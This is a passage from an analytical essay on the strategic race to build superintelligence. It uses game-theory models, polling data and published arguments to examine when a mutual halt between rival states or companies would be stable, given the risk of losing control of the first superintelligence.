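Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI probably will not eliminate countries' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To prevent retaliation, a country would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever they launched. Submarines are especially hard to find because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.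 One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single submarine could still face devastating retaliation.

AI could help an attacker find submarines and missile trucks by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as playing recordings of submarines underwater or hiding the trucks under netting. Destroying the enemy's government might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain no longer exists. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole attack beforehand. Lalwani asked whether a president would really trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

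Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposite view. He thinks a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than impossible, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. But much of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from design, testing and paperwork. If AI did that work and cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the leading country could build ten for the price of each new enemy missile. It could also afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. The lagging country could build more missiles, but each would cost more than the leader would spend to stop it.

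Winter-Levy mentioned an estimate of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for American defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale's tenfold saving would cut this to $350 billion, which the United States could afford, and a defence of that size might be enough if a first strike had already destroyed most of Russia's arsenal. But Pimpale's case is stronger on cost than on whether a president could be confident in the defence, since the president would be risking American cities on a collection of systems that had never worked together in a war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that their own case is weakest if AI progress is very fast, because their countermeasures take time.

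If nuclear powers can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, the winner of the race to build superintelligence may get much richer but can't dictate to a nuclear rival on the matters the rival cares about most. If the rival might lose its ability to retaliate, it has a reason to attack early, and a strong suspicion that its weapons will become useless could be enough.

### What a company would win

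A company that builds superintelligence first gets the profits and prestige, but the whole world shares the disaster if it escapes human control. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, like smoke from a factory. A factory owner can live upwind of the smoke, but the head of an AI company would die in an extinction like everyone else. This gives him a selfish reason to be careful, but only to the extent that he values his own life. If he gives much less weight to the other eight billion lives, he may accept a risk that is reasonable for him but terrible for the world. His company can't lose more than everything it has, and it may lose that anyway if a competitor builds superintelligence first.

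Besides money, a founder might hope to live long enough to benefit from medicine that superintelligence could invent, or to be remembered as the person who made it possible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a World Economic Forum podcast that AI will help cure cancer and may help eradicate tropical diseases, then spoke of "immense and grave risks." Someone who believes in both the benefits and the risks can sincerely regard building superintelligence as a service to humanity.

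Company leaders have nevertheless said that they would like to slow down together. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to Robert Wright's account of the interview, reproduced in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement says that both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

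The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed (Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Altman said putting safety first would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). He also told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested a coordinated plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over the idea.

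These statements fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt, so they don't show which game the companies are in. In both games the players prefer a mutual halt to mutual building, so they would welcome a pause that bound everyone. The games differ in what a player would do if it could safely break the pause while the others kept it, and Chang's question didn't cover that. A slower pace is also much less than a halt, since a company could want the last steps towards superintelligence to take five years instead of two and still intend to take them.

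### What the public would win

Most people would neither own nor control a superintelligence, whoever built it. They would get whatever benefits its owners sold or shared, but would run the same risk of extinction as the owners. They could reasonably be less keen on building it than companies and governments are, and US polls suggest that Americans are wary.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults conducted between 17 and 23 February. 63% said AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, while 40% expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. These questions were about AI in general rather than superintelligence, and people may have been thinking of their jobs or their privacy.

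The Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose president is Tegmark, asked about superintelligence more directly in a poll of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. Participants first read a description of "superhuman AI" that would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% wanted developers either to wait for proof that they could make it safe and controllable or never to build it. The full report shows that 30% chose never.

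The description may have alarmed some people who had never thought about the subject, but it mentioned both sides. Tegmark's summary was less careful. He said in the Future of Life Institute's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence," apparently counting everyone except the 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as supporting continued development under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous. The 64% who favored caution are an impressive majority, but that is 31 points below Tegmark's figure.

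Many Americans also want their country to lead in AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, June 2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. Three times as many believed that China was ahead as believed that the United States was. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 59% considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. People can consistently want nobody to build it and still want their own country to be first if somebody does, which matches the preferences of a player in a stag hunt.

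The Future of Life Institute published its poll in the same week as the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A person could sign this and still think that superintelligence would be wonderful once somebody knew how to control it. The statement therefore supports the claim that nobody should build superintelligence now, but it is little evidence of whether anybody could ever benefit from it.

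Public opinion may not have much effect on what happens. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and somebody who wants a halt may care more about prices or healthcare. AI companies and their investors have a great deal of money at stake in this one issue, so they will lobby harder than a worried majority. A government might also run its project in secret. Many people already seem resigned. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed despite their misgivings, and in Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Even if American voters did force a halt, it would stop only American projects, and Chinese ones could continue.

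### The case for taking the gamble

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If a controlled superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, every year without it would lead to more deaths than most wars. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). People who want a ban use the slogan "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease will, and a successful operation could bring many healthy years.

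His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone's yearly risk of death could fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the average becomes (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

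The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk would be one-third. Under the same calculation, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is slightly better than a certain 40, a trade many people would refuse. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, so that each extra century mattered less than the one before, the limit would be 83%, still far higher than the risk most people would accept from any other technology.

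People who expect to die soon have the most reason to hurry. By the same arithmetic, a ruler or founder who expected to live ten more years and cared only about his own lifespan would accept a risk of up to 99.3%. The people in charge are often old, which is one reason to doubt that self-interest alone will restrain them.

Bostrom finds that if safety research reduces the risk over time, the best plan is often to wait, typically for a few years at most. There is no point in waiting if that research advances very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it advances very fast. He favours moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause is also hardest to keep at that point, because each side would be closest to winning.

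The largest objection to Bostrom's figures is that they count only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and anyone who gives those people much weight should accept a far smaller risk and a longer delay. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out. The online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the best timeline overall would also depend on other important factors. His simplest comparison also omits the possibility that a superintelligence stays under control but serves a dictator, who might withhold the medicine from people he disliked.

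AI short of superintelligence might also find many of the cures, in which case people would lose less by waiting. But it would have to find a great many to change the calculation much. If ordinary progress raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall only from 97% to 93%.

Bostrom's argument is about whether humanity should build superintelligence. It gives no country or company a reason to be first unless it expects the others to keep the benefits for themselves. But it makes a permanent mutual halt less attractive to everyone. If two governments accepted his figures and thought the risk was low, they could both prefer mutual building to a mutual halt, which game theorists call deadlock.

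Yampolskiy's estimate of more than 99% is too high to justify launching even in Bostrom's simplest model. At 99%, launching would leave the average person with 14 expected years of life instead of 40. Bostrom and Yampolskiy could therefore agree that almost nobody gains from building a superintelligence that is practically certain to escape. At 10%, someone who counts only the living could reasonably want to build it, while someone who counts future generations could reasonably be horrified.

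## How high the risk must be before a mutual halt is stable

A mutual halt is stable if neither player would gain by breaking it first. Much of the writing on the race to superintelligence assumes that at least one would. Aschenbrenner dismisses treaties for this reason. Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Another RAND report, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

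But people can race without having a good selfish reason to. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has poor reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are pulling theirs in. Whether it should leave its horse outside depends on how likely the soldiers are, and on how bad they would be compared with how good the treasure would be.

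### The risk threshold

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher posted a simple model of this choice on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, under the title *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. W is the payoff from winning, which means building the first superintelligence and keeping control of it. L is the payoff from losing to a rival who keeps control of theirs. D is the payoff each player gets if the first superintelligence escapes control, and p is the chance that it does. If nobody builds, nothing changes and both players get 0, so W is positive while L and D are negative. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

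| What happens | Average payoff to the player |
|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 |
| Builds alone | (1 − p)W + pD |
| Halts alone | (1 − p)L + pD |
| Both build | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD |

A player who expects its rival to halt has to compare only the first two rows. The mutual halt is stable if building alone is worth less than 0:

(1 − p)W + pD < 0

Writing |D| for the size of the loss, this becomes (1 − p)W < p|D|, and then W < p(W + |D|). So the halt is stable if

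p > W / (W + |D|)

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the probability of loss of control above which building alone is worse than a mutual halt. It depends only on how bad loss of control is compared with how good winning is.

| Loss of control compared with winning | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 25% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

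The post's author considers a ratio of nine fairly conservative, because loss of control would probably mean extinction, and finds a ratio of ninety-nine plausible. With a ratio of nine, Dario Amodei's and Elon Musk's public estimates of 10% or more would already meet or exceed the threshold.

One commenter on the post objected that winning could be at least as good as loss of control is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the whole universe. The commenter then decided that real leaders don't think that way, but might hope to escape old age.

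Bostrom's simplest calculation, which gave a limit of 97%, uses the same formula but includes that hope. Winning would add 1,360 years and loss of control would take away 40, so winning is 34 times as good as loss of control is bad, and the threshold is 1,360/1,400. The limit is much lower if people care less about years in the distant future. It would fall to 44% at the discount rate of 3% a year that Bostrom uses to work out the best launch date.

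The prospect of getting richer justifies much less risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) supposes that AI could raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but would carry a one-off chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income added about the same amount of happiness, the highest acceptable risk would be 35%. Economists usually assume that extra money loses its value faster. On two common versions of this assumption, the limit is 4.9% or 1.9%, and even infinite wealth would raise these only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does.

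Jones asks what would be best for a whole society and leaves out the satisfaction of dominating rivals. Still, a threshold of 10% looks too high, if anything, for a government that mainly wants its people to be richer, and far too low for a founder who mainly wants to live for centuries.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose each of two players values winning at +1, losing to a safe winner at −1, loss of control at −9 and a mutual halt at 0. The halt becomes stable when the risk of loss of control reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

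| Chance of losing control | Build alone | Both halt | Both build | Halt alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | Borderline |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |
| 100% | −9 | 0 | −9 | −9 | Weak harmony game |

At a 5% risk, a player who breaks the halt has a 95% chance of winning 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9. The expected value is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, which is better than the 0 from keeping the halt. Building is also better if the rival builds (−0.45 instead of −1.40). Both players therefore build, and both end up worse off than if they had halted.

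At a 20% risk, breaking the halt is worth 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.00. A purely selfish player that expects its rival to halt therefore does better by halting too, although mutual building is still an equilibrium.

At 100% risk, it makes no difference who builds, so halting is never worse than building. This is the case Yampolskiy describes. In this example, the only builder does better than the only player to halt by 2(1 − p), which is 1.60 at 20% risk and 0.02 at 99%. But a mutual halt can be stable while this difference remains. Even if Yampolskiy lowered his estimate from more than 99% to 11%, neither player would gain by breaking the halt.

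In this model, safety research can leave both players worse off. Suppose they are keeping a halt, and research cuts the chance of losing control from 20% to 5%. Building alone is now worth 0.50, so each is tempted to break the halt. If both do, they get −0.45 each instead of 0. If they could find a way to keep the halt until the risk fell much further, say to 1%, they would each lose only 0.09 by both building.

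### Why the fear of losing drops out

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments whom the post quotes, claimed that the logic of deterrence fails for superintelligence unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%." He argued that if the other side secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, a country that held back has lost and can't retaliate by building its own.

Ash is right that this would be terrible for the country that held back. But L, the payoff from losing, does not appear in the threshold. A player deciding whether to break a mutual halt chooses between building alone and nobody building, and it doesn't lose to its rival either way. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1 in the example with a 20% risk, halting alone would be worth −5.80 instead of −2.60, and mutual building −3.40 instead of −1.80. Breaking the halt would still be worth −1.00 and keeping it 0.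 The fear of losing can't by itself turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean each player needs to be surer that the other will keep the halt, and that could be hard enough to prevent a halt.

Ash's 50% is the correct threshold for someone who thinks loss of control is exactly as bad as winning is good. A government might think this if it regards defeat as no better than extinction, and victory as good to the same degree. But a government can dread defeat without placing much value on victory. The states in Katzke and Futerman's argument care above all about survival, and such a state would gain little by defeating a rival who wasn't going to build anyway. If it valued winning at only 0.1 and loss of control at −9, its threshold would be about 1%. A frightened country is therefore easier to keep in a halt than an ambitious one, provided it trusts its rival not to build.

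### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman don't calculate a threshold for their trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They require only that the dangers of building superintelligence have a "non-negligible probability," and they illustrate the game with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this form, the table is a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff. By the usual convention, the row player's payoff comes first, so a country that halts while its rival builds gets 2 and the rival gets 0. Halting is then the better choice whatever the rival does (10 instead of 0 if the rival halts, 2 instead of 1 if it builds), so neither country needs to trust the other.

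Katzke and Futerman must have meant the column player's payoff to come first, because they write that if one player defects, the other should defect as well. In the usual order, their game is:

| | Halt | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Build | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The slip doesn't affect their argument, but "non-negligible" is too weak. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so for a halt to be stable, the dangers must be large enough to make building alone, and not only racing, worse than a mutual halt. A 5% chance of losing control is not negligible, but in the example with payoffs of +1 and −9 it still leaves the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

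On the other hand, Katzke and Futerman have good reason to count dangers besides loss of control, because the threshold applies to the total chance of any equally bad disaster that a builder brings on itself. If a country building alone had a 5% chance of losing control and a separate 6% chance of provoking an equally bad war, the combined chance would be 10.7%, just enough to make a halt stable in the example. A smaller disaster, such as a coup that the country eventually recovered from, would count for less.

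### When a halt is worth more or less than nothing

The model gives a mutual halt the value 0 because nothing changes if nobody builds. A real halt would probably have costs. Governments would have to pay for inspections and put up with foreign inspectors, and rules strict enough to stop superintelligence might also stop some useful AI. If the halt costs each player c, breaking it pays unless building alone is worth less than −c, and the condition becomes

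p > (W + c) / (W + |D|)

With winning worth +1 and loss of control −9, every 0.1 of cost adds one percentage point to the threshold.

| Value of a mutual halt | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 5% |
| 0 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 15% |
| −1 | 20% |
| −2 | 30% |

If halting hurts both players, they can also prefer mutual building to a mutual halt. When a mutual halt is worth −0.50 to each player and the chance of losing control is 5%, mutual building is slightly better (−0.45), so the game is deadlock. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma at about 5.6% and a stag hunt, in which a mutual halt is stable, at 15%. A halt could be much worse for an AI company whose investors are paying for the promise of superintelligence. If a halt would be worth −5 to the company because it would go bankrupt, its threshold for a stable mutual halt would be 60%.

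The harm attributed to a halt must be harm that the halt itself causes. People would keep dying of old age during a halt, but they were already dying before it, so the chance of saving them belongs in W. Counting those deaths again as a harm of halting would make the threshold too high.

A temporary halt could be worth more than 0. If the players expect to use it to reduce the risk to 5% and then build superintelligence together, with each gaining as much as a lone winner would, the halt is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.50 to each, and the threshold falls to 5%. If they expect the halt to end in a race instead, they again have to consider the chance of losing. Even if that race would be perfectly safe and each had an even chance of winning, the halt's value would depend on how bad losing is. If losing is worth −1, the halt is still worth 0. If losing is worth −5, the halt is worth −2, and the threshold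 rises to 30%. Ash's worry is therefore a better objection to a pause than to a permanent halt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a pause of this kind. A state that pauses is slower than a state that races, but it can still build superintelligence first, and if it does, the result is completely safe. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, losing to a safe winner is worth 0. Two equally capable states that both pause therefore get 0.5 each on average.

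In one case that Roussel and colleagues map, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Their formula then makes a mutual pause stable if the cost of losing control is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. The LessWrong rule requires a ratio of 5.7 at a 15% risk. Their ratio is lower mostly because they count gains and losses from defeat instead of from the mutual pause. Counted from the pause, it is 4.2, which is still lower because the state that breaks the pause might lose the race anyway.

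The winner's advantage matters in this model because somebody still wins after a pause. If the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the required cost falls from 1.6 to 0.8. It falls by about as much if racing raises a state's chance of winning to only 68% because nobody is sure how to build superintelligence.

### If the first superintelligence doesn't settle the outcome

The LessWrong model also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. If its owner controls it, it makes every later one safe, and if it escapes, no later one can stop it. A second project therefore adds no danger of its own.

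*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) varies this assumption in a model of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A player who starts the process gains 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two projects adds up, r = 1/4 gives a deadlock, r = 3/4 a prisoner's dilemma, and r = 3/2 a game in which refraining is best whatever the other player does. If two projects do no more expected damage than one, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt instead.

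A mutual halt is stable in both versions whenever r is more than 1, because a player who breaks it starts only one project. The assumption therefore doesn't change the threshold, but it does affect what a player should do if its rival builds.

Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours in a duplex who both like candles but suspect that the house is extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn it down as surely as two. If the danger were instead that any candle might fall over, a second candle would add to it. The danger from superintelligence is more like the flammable house if no method of control can work, and more like the falling candle if methods can work but a particular team might make a mistake. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies in between.

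In the example with payoffs of +1, −1 and −9, suppose that two superintelligences each independently have a 20% chance of escaping, and that either escape would be a disaster for everyone. If both players build, the chance of disaster is 36% and each player's expected payoff is −3.24. A player who halts alone gets −2.60, so it should halt even if its rival builds. The same holds whenever each system's risk is between about 11% and 100%, so the game is a stag hunt only between 10% and about 11%. The post's author makes the same point in reply to a comment, without these numbers.

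That result is probably too optimistic. A winner that controlled its own superintelligence would have a strong reason to shut down the loser's before it could escape, and might well be able to. The second project would then add less than the full 20% risk, and halting unilaterally would be worthwhile only at a higher risk, if at all.

### Unequal players

Two players who face the same risk of losing control can have different thresholds. If losing control is nine times as bad for the first player as winning is good, that player's threshold is 10%. If it is only twice as bad for the second, the second's threshold is 33%. At a risk of 20%, the first would keep a mutual halt but the second would break it. The halt is stable only if the risk is above both thresholds. Jones observes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because they have more to gain from extra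 income. A poorer country might have a higher threshold for the same reason.

Being ahead in the race doesn't affect the threshold in the LessWrong model, because a player who builds alone is certain to finish first. But it can make the leader prefer racing to a mutual halt. With payoffs of +1, −1 and −9 and a 5% risk, a player with an 80% chance of winning gets 0.12 on average if both build, more than the 0 it would get from a mutual halt. So the leader would refuse a treaty that its rival would accept. Once the risk is above 10%, both would prefer a mutual halt and neither would gain by breaking it.

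In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country that is behind has more reason to race. Suppose the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning if both pause, and the other assumptions stay the same. The frontrunner gains so little from racing that it should pause if losing control would be at least 0.04 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 53% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, so it should pause only if losing control would be at least 3.1 times as bad as a safe win is good. For two equal states, the threshold was 1.6 times.

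The two models differ on who is hard to restrain because they give a lone builder different chances of winning. If the frontrunner stops completely during a halt, either side is certain to win by building while the other stops. If the frontrunner only slows down, it may still win, and the laggard has much more to gain from speeding up.

### Players who don't weigh the odds

All these thresholds assume that players multiply each payoff by its probability and choose the option with the largest total, but some leaders might not. A leader who considered only the worst possible result would never break a mutual halt, however small the risk. If a leader instead treated any risk below 15% as practically zero, they would break the halt at a 12% risk, even though the example's threshold is 10%.

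Participants in a simplified AI race experiment gave surprisingly little attention to the size of the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

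The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead.

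This is only weak evidence about governments. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while loss of control would hurt everyone, and the participants had much less to lose than a government would. Leaders would also have months to consider the odds, and advisers to help them. But if they behaved at all like the participants, raising the danger from 5% to 20% might not make them halt, especially if they had just seen a rival speed up.

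## Why one builder can undo everyone else's restraint

A nuclear power that doesn't strike first can still retaliate if attacked, but a state that doesn't build superintelligence has no comparable response if a rival builds it. If the rival keeps control of it, the state that held back is at the rival's mercy. If the rival loses control, both suffer the same catastrophe. The risk threshold applies to a player deciding whether to break a halt that everyone else is keeping, so it doesn't help a player who expects someone else to build.

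### When the rival builds anyway

In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, joining a rival's race is worth (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD, and halting alone is worth (1 − p)L + pD. (W, L and D are the payoffs from winning, losing and loss of control, and p is the chance of losing control.) Joining is therefore better by

(1 − p)(W − L)/2

If the rival builds, the catastrophe term, pD, is in a player's payoff whether it builds or halts, so the term cancels. Halting alone doesn't make the world safer, because the rival's superintelligence is as likely to escape as the player's own would have been. It only changes who might own a superintelligence that stays under control. As long as p is below 1 and winning is better than losing, a player whose rival builds does better by building too. Mutual building therefore remains an equilibrium, however bad loss of control would be.

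With winning worth +1, losing −1 and loss of control −9, the two decisions come apart like this:

| Chance of losing control | Gain from breaking a mutual halt | Gain from joining a rival's race |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.50 | +0.95 |
| 20% | −1.00 | +0.80 |
| 50% | −4.00 | +0.50 |
| 99% | −8.90 | +0.01 |

At a 50% risk, a player would lose 4 by breaking a halt first but gain 0.50 by joining a rival who had already broken it.

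When the risk is close to 100%, the gain from joining is too small to matter. The formula leaves out the cost of the project. If building cost a player 0.05 in the same units, joining would stop being worthwhile once the risk passed 95%. Anyone who shared Yampolskiy's estimate of more than 99% would then do better to halt, even while a rival was building.

Nuclear retaliation doesn't save the country that carries it out either, but the expectation of it can deter an attacker. In the game between two armed countries, striking first was worth −2 instead of a gain because the victim would hit back, and a country could lower its attacker's payoff further by putting more of its missiles on submarines. A state that halts can't lower a builder's payoff this way. It might threaten to sabotage the project before it is finished, but if that fails, only fear of losing control holds the builder back.

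In a blog post, *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues are hopeful because an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its own developer, which gives the developer a selfish motive to stop. But it also threatens those who abstained, so if 190 countries stop and one builds, all 191 run the full risk.

### Building out of fear

A state may race to build superintelligence even if it doesn't want it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders accept a 10% risk of losing control of their own superintelligence because they see a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. Suppose loss of control and Chinese dominance are each worth −9, while a safe American superintelligence and the status quo are each worth 0. Building then has an expected value of −0.9 and halting has an expected value of −1.8, so the Americans build, although all they gain is protection from China.

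Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, thought such behaviour was a problem for the theory that states care above all about survival. No nation can outlive humanity, so a state that wants to survive should want to remove any threat to humanity. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may leave such a threat in place because removing it would expose the state to a more likely one.

The result depends heavily on how bad Chinese dominance would be. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If dominance were valued at −1 instead of −9, the expected loss from halting would be only 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 0.36, and the Americans should halt. The two choices have equal expected losses when dominance is valued at −4. A 20% suspicion therefore justifies a 10% gamble only for leaders who think living under Chinese dominance would be at least 44% as bad as humans losing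 control.

Each side's suspicion may also strengthen the other's. Chinese leaders can make the same calculation about America, and news of an American project would give them more reason to start their own.

### Tan's suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, found the same cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI. Under the theory of real options, which deals with the timing of irreversible investments, investors should usually wait when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan (2025) begins *The Suicide Region* by asking why the United States and China are speeding up instead.

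In the model, two states watch the value of AGI, V, rise and fall unpredictably. Either can deploy at any time by paying a cost I. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. With probability π the AGI is safe, and otherwise it causes a global ruin that costs each state D. (D is a positive cost here, and π corresponds to 1 − p.) More time spent on safety research raises π, with diminishing returns. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

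Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Tan then looks for the value of AGI, V, at which a state would be indifferent between leading and following. Both payoffs include the same term for the cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when they are set equal, leaving πV = I. No matter how costly ruin would be, states race to deploy once V exceeds I/π, which Tan calls the preemption threshold.

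But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls this value the survival threshold, and the suicide region is the gap between the two thresholds. In that region, a state expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by letting its rival deploy.

Suppose the investment costs 1, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and ruin means a loss of 9. States race once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying it brings an expected loss unless it is worth at least 3.50. At a value of 2, the leader's expected payoff is −1.2 and the follower's is −1.8, so each state would rather lead.

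| Cost of ruin | States race above | Deploying is profitable above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| 90 | 1.25 | 23.75 |

The suicide region widens as the harm from ruin increases, meaning that states would race at a loss over a larger range of values. The value at which they start racing stays at 1.25, so greater harm doesn't draw more states into the race.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, would not slow the race by itself. That follows if governments learn from the disaster only that ruin would be worse than they thought. After a real accident, they would probably also conclude that ruin is more likely than they thought. If they cut their estimate of π from 80% to 40%, the preemption threshold would double to 2.50, and states that were racing at a value of 2 would stop.

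Greater fear of ruin does encourage racing if each state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the harm from ruin multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of success. If a state gives itself an 80% chance of building a safe AGI and its rival 70%, and the harm from ruin is set at 9, the premium is 0.9 and the preemption threshold drops from 1.25 to 0.125, so the state deploys sooner. Tan thinks several heads of AI companies reason this way, including Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to competitors he considered badly aligned.

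The same term should restrain a state that knows it is more careless than its rival. Suppose the payoffs are +1, −1 and −9, and a player has a 30% chance of losing control while its rival has a 10% chance. Joining the race is worth −1.9 to the careless player and leaving it to the rival is worth −1.8, so the careless player should halt even though the rival is building. But few governments are likely to believe they are the more careless side.

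*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that, above a critical market size, competition leads firms to race to AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value.

### The alternative to building

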